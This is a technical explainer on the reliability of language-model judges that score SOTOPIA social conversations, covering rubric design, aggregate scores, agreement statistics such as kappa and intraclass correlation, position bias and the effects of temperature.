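# How reliable a language model is as a judge of social conversations

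## How a language model scores a social conversation

A large language model is a program that has learned from a great deal of text to continue a piece of writing, one word or fragment at a time. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. Researchers also have models talk to one another, for example to haggle over a price, ask a friend for a favour, plan a trip together or keep a secret. Each participant in such a conversation is called an agent, whether it is a model or a human. Judging how well each agent did is the hard part. A program can't check a conversation between two friends about whose turn it is to drive the way it can check a sum, and two sensible people may disagree about how the conversation went.

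Researchers usually give the transcript to another language model, the judge, along with a rubric, which is a set of written instructions on which qualities to score and on what scale. They treat the judge's scores as measurements and use them to rank models, and some also train new models to raise them. How reliable the scores are depends first on how they are produced. One example is the rubric from *SOTOPIA* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), which is still widely used. *SOTOPIA* introduced a text environment in which two agents play characters with their own goals, and its rubric has seven separately scored qualities, or dimensions, for judging the result.

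### An episode

An episode in SOTOPIA is one complete conversation. It starts from a scenario, two characters and a private goal for each. In one scenario, a man is selling an antique chair on his patio for $100 and another person is interested in it. Both characters know this, but each knows only their own goal. The buyer's goal is to get the chair for $80, and the seller's is to sell it for $90.

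Each character has a name, an age, an occupation, a personality, values, a way of making decisions and a secret. The relationship between the characters determines how much of this profile the other agent can see. Strangers see none of it, acquaintances see a few public facts, and friends, relatives and romantic partners see everything except the secret. So a conversation about the same chair with the same two prices can go differently when the characters change. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4, an OpenAI model, draft 90 scenarios and 40 characters, then checked and corrected the drafts by hand. They used five pairs of characters for each scenario, which made 450 tasks.

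The agents take turns. On its turn, an agent may speak, gesture, perform a physical action (all in text), do nothing, or leave. The episode ends when one of them leaves or after 20 turns, a limit the researchers chose because human players could usually finish in that many.

No price for the chair gives both agents what they want. If they settle on $85, each misses its target by $5, and the judge has to turn that into a score.

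### What the judge reads and writes

The judge gets the whole transcript and both private goals, so it has more information than either agent had. It also needs the character profiles to judge whether each agent stayed in character and whether a secret got out. For each agent and each dimension, it writes out its reasoning and then gives an integer score, which makes fourteen scores per episode. The reasoning comes first because a model produces each word based on the words before it, so the written reasoning can inform the score. Zhou and colleagues used gpt-4-0613, a version of GPT-4, as their judge and set its temperature, which controls the randomness of its word choice, to 0.

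The table lists the seven dimensions with their original ranges and a summary of each instruction. The last two columns show average scores from the 2023 experiments for GPT-4 and MPT-30b-chat, the best and weakest of the four models that Zhou and colleagues tried as agents.

| Dimension | Range | What the judge has to assess | GPT-4 | MPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal completion | 0 to 10 | Restate the agent's goal, then say how far the agent achieved it | 7.62 | 4.10 |
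| Believability | 0 to 10 | Whether the agent behaves naturally and in keeping with its character | 9.28 | 6.17 |
| Knowledge | 0 to 10 | What the agent learned, and whether it was new and important to the agent | 3.73 | 2.11 |
| Relationship | -5 to 5 | How the relationship stood before and after, including effects on status and reputation | 1.94 | 0.58 |
| Financial and material benefits | -5 to 5 | What the agent gained or lost, from cash and food to jobs and stock | 0.81 | 0.28 |
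| Secrets | -10 to 0 | What the agent wanted to keep private, and whether it did | -0.14 | -0.07 |
| Social rules | -10 to 0 | Whether the agent broke moral rules or laws | -0.07 | -0.09 |

A negative relationship score means that the two speakers parted on worse terms than they began, and zero means no change. Scores for secrets and social rules cannot rise above zero because Zhou and colleagues regard discretion and decent conduct as the baseline.

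Some of the instructions are much more detailed than others. For believability, the judge gets a short list of problems to look for, such as an agent that confuses its own identity with the other's, repeats things for no reason or is too polite for the occasion. For social rules, it gets one sentence about moral rules or laws and a note that a negative score means a violation. The paper's own definition of that dimension is broader and includes ordinary manners. Its example is talking loudly in a library, which a judge that follows the instruction strictly might not penalize.

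The scales also give little guidance on middle scores. The one for goal completion specifies only that 0 is minimal achievement, 10 is complete achievement, and higher is better. The judge has to decide whether a buyer who wanted to pay $80 and paid $85 deserves a 5 or an 8. The goals in many of the bargaining scenarios give a hint, since they include a penalty for a price significantly worse than the target and a bonus for a better one, but they don't specify the size of either. The same action can also raise the score on one dimension and lower it on another. A buyer who says early on that $80 is the most he had hoped to pay may win the seller's sympathy and score higher on relationship, but he may score lower on secrets, because the instruction for that dimension covers private intentions.

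### The overall score

Zhou and colleagues also average the seven dimensions into one figure for overall performance, which they use to compare pairings of models. Later papers often print it beside the goal score as "overall" or "average". It is the plain mean. For GPT-4 as an agent:

(7.62 + 9.28 + 3.73 + 1.94 + 0.81 - 0.14 - 0.07) / 7 = 23.17 / 7 = 3.31

The same sum gives 2.93 for GPT-3.5, 2.52 for Llama-2-70b-chat and 1.87 for MPT-30b-chat.

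The seven dimensions all have ranges ten points wide, so they nominally count equally, but a dimension can separate two agents only as much as their scores on it differ. GPT-4's seven scores add up to 10.09 points more than those of MPT-30b-chat, the weakest model in the test. Goal completion accounts for 3.52 of those points and believability for 3.11, together about two-thirds of the gap. Secrets and social rules together account for -0.05. GPT-4 did slightly worse than MPT-30b-chat on secrets, which the models' average scores of 3.31 and 1.87 don't show.

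These practical weights also depend on who is being compared. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 differ by 2.64 points before dividing by seven, and believability accounts for only 0.13 points of that gap, about a twentieth, because both models scored above 9 on it. In another comparison using the same rubric and formula, believability made up almost a third of the gap.

Averaging the dimensions into one overall score matters most when failures are rare and serious. Suppose an agent gives away a critical secret in one episode out of twenty, scoring -10 on secrets. Its average on secrets drops by 0.5, but its overall score drops by only 0.07, and an average gain of half a point on goal completion cancels that loss. Someone choosing an agent to handle confidential business would want to know about that episode, and the secrets column shows the drop more clearly than the overall score.

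The overall score, a plain mean, can also rank agents differently from the goal score. In *Towards Communication-Efficient Social Intelligence in Language Agents*, Gong, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to reach its goals in fewer words. Across 450 settings it had the best goal score of the methods they compared, 5.61 against 5.28 for the runner-up. The runner-up had the better overall score, 2.79 against 2.71, and its higher relationship score, 1.49 against 0.82, is more than enough to explain that. Which agent is better depends on how much weight one gives to parting on good terms, and the plain mean sets that weight without anyone having chosen it. Sotopia's creators warn on the project page that a single score cannot capture the richness of such interactions.

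### One name, several scores

With the original ranges, the overall score can run from about -4.29 to about 5.71. An agent at the bottom of every scale gets three zeros, two scores of -5 and two of -10, for a mean of -30/7. An agent at the top of every scale has a mean of 40/7.

Two later papers instead put the overall score between -25/7 and 45/7: Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Social Learning via Mode Policy Optimization for Language Agents*, and Wang, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Social Intelligence in LLMs with Hierarchical Reasoning and Utterance-Level Goal Rewarding*. Both also list the range for financial and material benefits as 0 to 10 instead of -5 to 5. This raises the minimum and maximum of the sum by five points each, which exactly explains the different limits. The descriptions of the dimensions in the two appendices match almost word for word, and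 the second team took its method of collecting data from the first, so both differences may well come from a single mistake.

The different range may only be a mistake in the description. Both papers refer readers to the original paper for the detailed evaluation prompts, and if their judge used the original instruction, their scores are on the original scale regardless of the range given in the appendix. The averages they report don't show which scale was used, because a score such as the 3.76 for GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, is possible under either range.

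In the original rubric, an agent that neither gains nor loses money gets 0 for finances. If the judge did score finances from 0 to 10, it might reasonably give the same agent a 5, as the midpoint, which would raise the overall score by 5/7, or 0.71, with no change in the conversation. The whole gap between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 in 2023 was 0.38. The judge might instead still give 0 to an agent that breaks even, but then it couldn't give a lower score to one that loses money. Comparisons within either paper would still hold, because each paper scored all its methods with the same judge and rules, but a 3.9 from one of these papers couldn't safely be compared with a 3.3 from 2023.

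Other papers depart openly from the original. In *LIFELONG-SOTOPIA*, Goel and Zhu (2025) link up to 40 episodes so that the characters build up a shared history. They found that the GPT-4 judge rated believability too high late in these chains, so they added a checklist of eight faults, such as repeating a sentence or chatting on after both goals are settled. The revised score, still called believability, loses five points for each fault down to a minimum of zero, so two faults reduce a perfect 10 to zero.

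*AURA* (2026), a paper on agents that draw out people's unstated needs, reports an "overall quality" of 7.87 out of 10 on SOTOPIA's dimensions. This cannot be the plain mean of the dimension scores, which has a maximum of 5.71. Given the paper's scores for goal completion (9.5), believability (9.0), secrets (-0.67) and social rules (-2.13), the mean could be at most 5.10, even with the highest possible score on every other dimension.

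To get a single reward between 0 and 1, *ALSO* (2026) converts each dimension to that range before averaging. All seven original ranges are ten points wide, so this is the same as adding 30/7 to the plain mean and dividing by ten. GPT-4's 3.31, for example, becomes 0.76. Rescaling doesn't change the order of the agents, and dimensions whose scores vary little still tend to have little effect on the total.

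The same test set name can also refer to different tasks in different papers. Zhou and colleagues used "SOTOPIA-hard" for the 20 tasks that were hardest for GPT-4, but several later papers use it for 70 tasks (14 scenarios with five pairs of characters each). Before comparing two overall scores, a reader needs to know the judge, the tasks, the score ranges, the formula and any added penalties.

### Scoring one transcript or comparing two

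All of this scoring is pointwise, meaning the judge rates one episode at a time on a scale. The alternative is pairwise judging, in which the judge compares two episodes and picks the better one.

Pairwise judging avoids the trouble with the middle of the scale, because the judge only has to decide whether a buyer who paid $85 did better than one who paid $88, not what score $85 deserves. But the verdict doesn't show how much better the winner was or whether both were bad, and it makes little sense unless the two episodes come from the same task. Pairwise judging can also take more judgments, since eight methods need eight pointwise scores on each task but make 28 possible pairs. Pointwise scores are probably popular because they are easy to average over hundreds of episodes and to put in a table beside other people's results, although comparing them with other people's results is less useful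 than it seems.

A study can use both pointwise and pairwise scoring. Wang, Li and colleagues had GPT-4o score their agents pointwise on the SOTOPIA rubric. To check the model's scores, they then asked three human annotators to compare their method's episodes in pairs with those of three other methods, on goal completion, relationship and financial benefit.

### Why the judge is a model, and which model

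The main reason for using a language model as the judge is the labour that human rating takes. Zhou and colleagues recruited human raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, where 43 of 235 workers passed the qualification round. Two workers rated each episode, taking around 10 to 15 minutes each at $12.40 an hour. Rating a single run through the 450 tasks, with one pairing of models, would therefore take 150 to 225 hours of work. The researchers had humans rate 222 episodes and left the rest to GPT-4, because they had found its ratings close enough to the human ones on some dimensions, especially goal completion.

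Studies have since grown larger. *Agentic Social Strategy Discovery* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared eight methods on 900 configurations each, for a total of 7,200 dialogues. The study used two judges, and each final dialogue was scored three times. At ten minutes per dialogue, one person would need 1,200 hours to read them all once, which is too slow for researchers who want to try a variant of their method the following week.

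The choice of judge has also changed. Goel and Zhu still used GPT-4 in 2025, and both papers with the altered financial range use GPT-4o. In the autumn of 2026, several teams turned to newer Chinese models. Gong, Xu and colleagues use DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) use Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max for the SOTOPIA ratings in *What Makes a Social Agent's Interactions Effective?* Gong, Wang and colleagues use Qwen3.8-Max as their main judge and DeepSeek-V4-Pro as a second.

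The 2023 human ratings tested gpt-4-0613 as a judge, not these newer models. The newer models also score the same dialogues differently. Using the same rubric, Qwen3.8-Max gave the method that Gong, Wang and colleagues propose an average goal score of 7.22, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave it 6.82.

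## What it means for a judge to be reliable

People use "reliable" to mean several things, so the gap between the scores from Qwen3.8-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Pro doesn't in itself make either of them an unreliable judge. In *Can You Trust LLM Judgments?*, Schroeder and Wood-Doughty (2024) use it to mean consistent, and accept that a reliable judge may be consistently wrong. *Evaluating AI Agents* (kaiqi, 2026), a post on Microsoft's Foundry blog, also requires a reliable judge to agree with other judge models and with humans. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) adds robustness to bias and a procedure that outsiders can audit.

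### Five different claims

Someone who calls a judge reliable may be claiming any of these:

- Determinism: the judge produces exactly the same output every time it gets the same input.
- Repeatability: its scores barely move when it judges the same transcript again.
- Agreement between judges: different judge models give the same transcript similar scores.
- Agreement with humans: the judge's scores are close to those of human raters.
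- Validity: the scores track the quality they are meant to measure.

None of these guarantees the next. Even determinism doesn't guarantee repeatability, because output can be identical for reasons that have nothing to do with the judge. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, asked judges to score the same answers three times and at first got back exact copies in 99.8% of cases. The service that passed on the requests had stored the first response and was sending it again, which made the run-to-run noise look like zero. Fixing the random seed, the number from which a program derives its random choices, can also make the output repeat exactly, even though another seed might give a different score.

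A repeatable judge may still disagree with other judges. One might give the buyer who paid $85 a 5 every time, while another gives an 8 every time. Model judges can also agree with each other more than with people. In an experiment in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), GPT-3.5 and an early Claude model each picked the better of two chatbot answers or declared a tie. They matched each other on 68% of votes, but matched human users on only 54% and 53%. Models that learned from similar text may well make the same mistakes.

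A judge's agreement with humans depends on which humans it is compared with. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) describes a judge that agreed with at least one expert in 83% of cases, but with the majority of experts in only 51%. Even close agreement doesn't show that the judge's scores are valid. If an agent reveals a secret in a remark so casual that neither the human raters nor the judge notice it, they will all wrongly give the agent 0 for secrets.

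A model's scores can agree well with human scores and still be biased. In *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, Kishore (2026) simulated ratings of 120 requests written by language learners and built in a preference for length that the simulated human raters didn't share. The combined model scores still correlated at 0.88 with the human averages and met the usual standards for agreement. Yet every 9.5 extra words raised the model score by 0.23 points relative to the human score, on a scale of 0 to 5.

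### Where the errors come from

A simple model splits each score into four parts:

score = true quality + the judge's general leaning + an error tied to this transcript + the noise of this run

In the invented scores below, a human has rated five transcripts for goal completion, and a judge has rated each transcript three times. In this example, we treat the human score as the true quality.

| Transcript | Human | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Judge's mean |
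|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| C | 2 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| D | 6 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| E | 7 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

The judge gives 6 on average and the human gives 4, so the judge's general leaning is +2. The human gave transcript C a 2, so this leaning alone would bring the judge's score to 4. The judge's mean for C is 6, so the other +2 is an error specific to this transcript. Perhaps the buyer thanked the seller so warmly that the judge mistook a failed purchase for a successful one. The first run's score of 7 is the human's 2, plus 2 for the general leaning, 2 for the error on this transcript and 1 for noise.

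Lowering the temperature or averaging several runs reduces only the noise. It doesn't remove the extra two points for C, because the judge adds them on every run. Narrower questions, other judge models or different wordings of the rubric can reduce errors specific to a transcript, as long as they don't produce the same mistake. If the same judge scores two agents, looking only at the difference cancels its general tendency to score high or low. A researcher with some human ratings can also estimate that tendency and subtract it. When a checkable outcome such as the sale price answers the question, the researcher can use that instead of the judge.

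Repeated runs can make a judge look more reliable than it is, because they all contain the same transcript errors. In Kishore's simulated data, repeated runs of one judge with one wording had a Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure of agreement, of 0.91 to 0.94. Once Kishore also counted disagreements between models and between wordings as error, the reliability of a single score was 0.74. The largest source of error was that the models disagreed about which responses were better.

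The leaning cancels in a comparison only if the judge is equally generous to both agents. If it likes one agent's manner, it will overrate that agent in transcript after transcript, and adding more transcripts won't help. Anand worked out the consequence for tests with a single judge. As the number of test questions grows, the reliability of the systems' average scores approaches a ceiling:

ceiling = variance between systems / (variance between systems + variance of the judge's errors about particular systems)

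A reliability of 1 would mean no error. For questions from MT-Bench, a set of general questions for chatbots, Anand estimated a reliability ceiling of 0.80 with six current judges. Including an old judge, a deliberately weak one and a duplicate lowered it to 0.60. A reliability figure for "LLM judges" therefore means little without a list of the judges.

### The usual measures

The next table applies eight common measures to the five transcripts. The correlations use the judge's mean scores. The flip rate and the two kappas require yes-or-no verdicts, so a score of 5 or more counts as reaching the goal. The flip rate compares runs 1 and 2, and the kappas compare run 1 with the human's verdicts.

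| Measure | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Flip rate | transcripts whose verdict changes / all transcripts | 1/5 = 20% |
| Standard deviation across runs | √(Σ(score − mean)² / (k − 1)) | 1 for B and C, 0 for the rest |
| Pearson correlation | Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √(Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²) | 20 / √(20 × 26) = 0.88 |
| Rank correlation (Spearman) | 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)) | 1 − 12/120 = 0.90 |
| Cohen's kappa | (p − c) / (1 − c) | (0.80 − 0.48) / 0.52 = 0.62 |
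| Free-marginal kappa | (p − 1/q) / (1 − 1/q) | (0.80 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.60 |
| Intraclass correlation | (B − W) / (B + (k − 1)W) | 14.6 / 15.8 = 0.92 |
| McDonald's omega | (Σλ)² / ((Σλ)² + Σθ) | 43.5 / 45 = 0.97 |

The first two measures need only the judge's own repeated scores, and one can make a judge look much less consistent than the other. kaiqi ran GPT-4.1 100 times on the same input at temperature 0 and got forty 3s and sixty 4s on a five-point scale. Two of those runs picked at random would differ about 48% of the time, but the standard deviation is only about half a point. With a pass mark of 3, every run would pass, so the flip rate would be zero.

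The two correlations measure whether the judge's scores (x) rise and fall with the human's (y). Pearson's uses the scores themselves, and Spearman's uses their ranks. In Spearman's short formula, which assumes no ties, n is the number of transcripts and d is the difference between a transcript's two ranks. Both correlations are unaffected by a general leaning, so the judge in the example, which scores two points too high, would correlate with the human just as well without that leaning. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) tested 54 judges, of which 36 reached a correlation of 0.80 with human scores. Only 27 of those also passed a second test based on Cohen's kappa.

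Cohen's kappa corrects the raw agreement p for c, the agreement that two raters would reach by chance if each kept their own overall rate of each verdict. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In a small sample, one verdict can change kappa a lot. Run 2 differs from run 1 only in its verdict on transcript B, which lowers kappa from 0.62 to 0.29. On an 11-point scale, plain kappa penalizes a one-point miss as much as a ten-point miss, so researchers often use a weighted version that penalizes large misses more.

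Free-marginal kappa, also called Randolph's kappa, instead assumes that a guesser would use all q categories equally often. Zhou and colleagues used it to compare their human raters. *SOTOPIA-π* (2024), a follow-up paper on training agents, also used it, because its annotators didn't work in fixed pairs and Cohen's kappa needs the same two raters throughout. Free-marginal kappa depends heavily on the number of categories. In *SOTOPIA-π*, 79% raw agreement on believability gives a kappa of 0.58, while 82% on relationship gives 0.73. These figures are consistent with two categories for believability and three for relationship.

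The intraclass correlation measures how much of the variation in scores comes from differences between transcripts rather than from noise. The version used here is (B − W) / (B + (k − 1)W), where k is the number of runs, B is k times the variance of the transcripts' mean scores, and W is the average variance between runs of the same transcript. With k = 3, B = 15 and W = 0.4, the result is 0.92. If the five means had been 5, 6, 6, 6 and 7, the same amount of noise would have given 0.48, because the transcripts would be more alike even though the judge would be just as steady.

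*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) shows how misleading this dependence can be. When Claude Haiku 4.5 marked 180 short science answers against checklists, a related coefficient for yes-or-no items was 0.52, the same as for perfectly correct marking. In simulations that held the judge's error rate at 4.7%, changing only how much the answers differed in quality moved the coefficient from 0.01 to 0.68.

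McDonald's omega is the proportion of variation in the combined score that reflects a judgment shared by all the runs. For each run, λ measures how strongly its scores follow that shared judgment, and θ is the variance of its noise. The formula in the table assumes that noise is unrelated between runs, and the result also assumes that all three runs follow the shared judgment equally well. Omega is higher than the intraclass correlation here because it describes three runs combined instead of one.

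Schroeder and Wood-Doughty use "true" judgment to mean the part shared across runs, which includes the judge's general leaning and every error in judging a transcript that recurs from run to run. At temperature 0, omega was exactly 1 for all three of their small judge models on every benchmark, which shows that the runs agreed but not whether the judgments were right.

### A judge that always gives zero

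Suppose humans read 100 transcripts and find a broken social rule in five of them, while the judge gives every transcript a 0, the score for no violation. This is close to real results, since GPT-4's average social-rules scores for the best and weakest SOTOPIA agents in 2023 were both barely below zero.

The always-zero judge is repeatable, with a flip rate and standard deviation of zero. It agrees with the humans on 95% of transcripts but misses every violation. Free-marginal kappa with two categories is (0.95 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.90, which would normally count as excellent. Cohen's kappa is 0 because the agreement expected by chance, given how often the judge and the humans each report violations, is also 95%.

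If a judge gives every conversation the same score on a dimension, its Pearson correlation with the human ratings is undefined, because the formula comes to 0/0. Rank correlation, the intraclass correlation and omega across repeated runs are also undefined, because they too require variation in the scores. Averaging only the defined correlations would leave this dimension out instead of counting it as a failure.

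The same problem can arise from the human labels. RewardBench is a collection of answer pairs, each with one preferred answer. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) point out in *Reliability without Validity* that its standard loading program always puts the preferred answer first. The correct label is then the same for every pair, so Cohen's kappa is 0 for every judge, including good ones. After they shuffled the order, the kappas ranged from 0.62 to 0.90.

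So a kappa of 0 on social rules may mean that the judge is useless, or that nobody in the sample broke a rule. To tell the two apart, researchers need transcripts with known violations and a separate rate for each kind of mistake. Zhu's judge, for example, marked as present 10.4% of the points that were missing from an answer, but rejected only 0.1% of those that were present. Its overall error rate of 4.7% does not show this difference. The always-zero judge would miss 100% of violations and raise no false alarms.

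### Twenty-one judges on three benchmarks

Norman, Rivera and Hughes ran the largest of these comparisons in March and April 2026. They collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 models made by nine companies. Every judge compared pairs of answers at temperature 0, with extended reasoning switched off or limited. The researchers measured agreement with the benchmark's labels, consistency over three to five repeated runs for most judges, and bias towards answers in a particular position.

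| Benchmark | Pairs | What the labels record | Raw agreement | Cohen's kappa | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 2,391 | Which answer human experts preferred | 0.79 to 0.85 | 0.38 to 0.51 | 39 points |
| JudgeBench | 350 | Which answer is objectively correct | 0.65 to 0.96 | 0.27 to 0.88 | 24 points |
| RewardBench | 2,981 | Which answer is the chosen one | 0.83 to 0.96 | 0.62 to 0.90 | 10 points |

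Norman and colleagues attribute the gap between raw agreement and kappa to chance agreement, but chance can't account for all of the gap on MT-Bench. If the three possible verdicts (first answer, second answer, tie) were equally common, guessing would match the human verdict a third of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro's raw agreement of 0.849 would then correspond to a kappa of about 0.77, far above the 0.511 they report. This is probably because their raw figure leaves out pairs that humans called a tie, while the kappa seems to include them.

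Zheng and colleagues' 2023 results on the same benchmark show how much ties can matter. GPT-4 agreed with humans on 85% of votes when ties were excluded and 66% when they were included. If chance agreement is one half without ties and one third with them, the kappas are about 0.70 and 0.49. Comparing the 85% with the 0.49 gives a gap of 36 points, but 19 of those come from including ties and only 17 from correcting for chance. Kappa is still worth reporting beside raw agreement, provided that both cover the same pairs.

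The study's other results don't depend on that gap. Llama 3.3 70B had the fifth-highest kappa on MT-Bench, where the labels are human preferences, but the twentieth-highest on JudgeBench, where the labels record correctness. So a judge can predict people's preferences fairly well and still be poor at telling which answer is correct. MiniMax M2.7 showed the opposite pattern, ranking seventeenth on MT-Bench and fifth on JudgeBench.

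Two judges were highly repeatable but had a strong position bias. Qwen 3 8B had the highest self-agreement of any judge on MT-Bench, at 0.992, but when the researchers swapped the two answers, it changed its verdict on 19% of pairs there and 37% on JudgeBench. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.988 for self-agreement and changed 12% of its MT-Bench verdicts after a swap. Length had very little effect on the verdicts of any of the 21 judges on MT-Bench, with correlations between extra length and the verdict of about 0.01 or less. The length bias in Kishore's simulation therefore illustrates how a bias can go unnoticed, but it shouldn't be used to estimate the size of length bias in current models.

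All three benchmarks cover general tasks such as answering questions, mathematics, coding and following instructions. None includes conversations between two agents with private goals, and the judge picks the better of two answers instead of scoring one long conversation on seven dimensions. Qwen3.8-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the judges in the newest SOTOPIA studies, weren't among the 21 judges tested. The kappas therefore don't measure how reliable a judge is on social conversations, where it might do better or worse.

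## What the temperature setting changes

Norman and colleagues ran all 21 of their judges at temperature 0, as Zhou and colleagues had with the first SOTOPIA judge. Researchers usually choose 0 for stable scores. Both the stability they get and what they give up for it depend on how temperature affects the choice of each word.

### From probabilities to a score

A language model gives a probability to every word that could come next, and the software then draws one word at random according to those probabilities. Temperature, written T, changes the probabilities before the draw. The software raises each one to the power 1/T and divides by the total, so that they add up to 1 again:

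new probability of word i = p(i)^(1/T) / Σ p(j)^(1/T)

At T = 1, the formula leaves the probabilities unchanged. A lower temperature makes likely words more probable, and a higher one makes unlikely words more probable. The formula doesn't work at T = 0 because it would require dividing by zero, so the software takes the most probable word instead.

*The Necessity of Setting Temperature in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Sleem and colleagues, 2026) gives an equivalent formula using logits, the raw numbers that a model turns into probabilities. The paper points out that temperature never changes how the options rank by probability. If 7 is the most probable next word at one temperature, it is the most probable at every temperature.

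Suppose a judge has read transcript A and its next word will be the score for goal completion. At T = 1, the probabilities are 0.1 for a 6, 0.5 for a 7 and 0.4 for an 8. At T = 0.5, the power 1/T is 2, so the software squares each probability to get 0.01, 0.25 and 0.16. It then divides each result by their sum, 0.42, to get about 0.02, 0.60 and 0.38. At T = 0, the score is always 7.

For transcript B, the judge's probabilities are reversed: 0.4 for a 6, 0.5 for a 7 and 0.1 for an 8. The judge favours lower scores for B than for A, but at T = 0 it gives both a 7.

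| T | A: chance of 6, 7, 8 | A's average score | B's average score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19, 0.43, 0.38 | 7.19 | 6.81 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 0.10, 0.50, 0.40 | 7.30 | 6.70 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.02, 0.60, 0.38 | 7.36 | 6.64 | 0.71 |
| 0.1 | 0.00, 0.90, 0.10 | 7.10 | 6.90 | 0.19 |
| 0 | 0, 1, 0 | 7 | 7 | 0 |

The gap between A and B grows a little as the temperature falls from T = 1 to T = 0.5, because A loses most of its 6s and B loses most of its 8s. Below 0.5, 7s replace the other scores and the gap shrinks. Li and colleagues name 0.1 and 1 as the most common settings for judges, and the gap at 0.1 is only about a third of the gap at 1. Averaging several scores drawn at a higher temperature can recover the difference, but it takes more runs.

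Temperature 0 can also exaggerate a difference. If one transcript has a 51% chance of a 7 and a 49% chance of an 8, and another has the reverse, their average scores are 7.49 and 7.51 at temperature 1, but 7 and 8 at temperature 0.

### When the judge reasons first

In these examples, the score is the next word the model generates. The SOTOPIA judge writes its reasoning before each score, so temperature also affects every word of that reasoning.

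A judge's score at T = 0 can differ from the score it gives most often at T = 1, even though temperature doesn't change how the options rank by probability at each step. Suppose a judge is scoring the buyer who wanted the chair for $80 and paid $85. Its reasoning can open with the missed target (probability 0.4), the completed sale (0.3) or how small the difference was (0.3). The first opening leads to a 6, and the other two lead to an 8. The judge therefore gives an 8 in 60% of runs at T = 1, but always gives a 6 at T = 0 because it always opens with the missed target.

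Li and colleagues noticed something similar when they read individual outputs. Their judges tended to settle on one prominent point and reach a verdict quickly at low temperatures, but wrote fuller analyses and wavered more at high temperatures. This is weak evidence because it is an impression from a case study rather than a count, but it is what we would expect if low temperature keeps a judge on a single line of reasoning.

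### The argument for temperature 0

Zhou and colleagues set the temperature of their agents to 1 to get varied responses, and that of their judge to 0 to keep the evaluation stable. The reasoning behind the second choice goes roughly like this:

1. Stable scores are better than unstable ones.
2. At temperature 0, a judge's scores are stable.
3. So the judge should run at temperature 0.

Even if both premises are true, the argument applies only to the scoring. With agents at temperature 1, a second run of the same task produces a different conversation, which may deserve a different score, so scores can vary between runs even if the judge is perfectly stable.

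Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, asked two small OpenAI models to pick the better answer in each of 29 pairs. Each model judged every pair 50 times at temperature 1 and ten times at temperature 0. Yagubyan defines the flip rate as the share of runs that depart from the majority verdict on the same pair, which is not quite the same as the share of pairs whose verdict changes between two runs. The average flip rate fell from 13.3% at temperature 1 to 2.8% at temperature 0 for GPT-4o-mini, and from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini.

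Flip rates varied widely between pairs. At T = 1, GPT-4.1-mini never changed its verdict on 10 of the 29 pairs, but had a flip rate above 20% on eight others. At T = 0, its verdict still varied on seven pairs and split evenly on one of them. Yagubyan chose pairs in which both answers were good, so flips are probably rarer when one answer is clearly worse.

Yagubyan attributes the remaining flips to the servers, but position bias could also cause some of them. The main experiment shuffled the order of the two answers from run to run, and the runs at T = 0 repeated the same comparison. With the order shuffled, a judge that always chose the first answer would appear to change its verdict, and would pick each answer about half the time. GPT-4o-mini did favour the first answer. The figures of 2.8% and 7.9% may therefore include some flips caused by position bias, which no temperature setting would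 remove.

The effect of temperature on numerical scores varies considerably between models. In *Same Input, Different Scores*, Lau (2026) had five models score answers from a company's chatbot between 0 and 1 for relevance, accuracy and completeness, ten times each at temperatures 0 and 1. Gemini 2.5 Flash's scores became almost constant at temperature 0, and those of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini also became clearly steadier. The consistency of Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 hardly changed, and Haiku's completeness scores varied slightly more at temperature 0 than at 1. Lau also notes that some outputs broke the required format and led to wrong or invalid scores, so part of the variation may come from extracting the scores rather than from the judges.

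Sometimes a judge runs at the default temperature because nobody set one. In *Necessary but Not Sufficient*, Tamba (2026) examined an open-source program for safety tests from Japan's AI Safety Institute. The program didn't specify a temperature for its judge, so the model ran at the provider's default of 1.0. Over 20 identical runs, some borderline items passed only about half the time. Setting the temperature to 0 made the results more consistent, but the verdicts on one or two of seven borderline items still changed between runs. This happened even when Tamba also restricted the model to its single most probable word at every step, which should make its output identical every time.

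Seven borderline items are weak evidence of how often this happens overall. It seems to happen rarely with clear-cut material. In *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems of Large Language Models*, Biskupski and Kleber (2026) ran 12 judges with three prompts each over 534 short items, five times at T = 0. Most of the questions were like "is this answer harmful or not?" Even the least consistent combination of judge and prompt had 95.5% agreement across its runs.

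These results are consistent with each other if verdicts at T = 0 change mostly when the judge is close to a tie. *Safer or Luckier?* (2025), a paper on models as judges of safety, attributes the verdicts that changed at T = 0 to near-ties, where the judge rated the two options about equally and a tiny disturbance was enough to change the result. In kaiqi's test, GPT-4.1 sometimes gave a 3 and sometimes a 4 at T = 0, so it was presumably close to a tie at some point in every run.

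Judging with the SOTOPIA rubric probably produces many near-ties, because the rubric gives so little guidance on middle scores. Lau's results are consistent with this, since scores for completeness, arguably the vaguest of the three criteria, varied the most. However, none of these studies used conversations between agents with private goals, so there is no figure for the SOTOPIA rubric itself.

### Why the same request can get two answers

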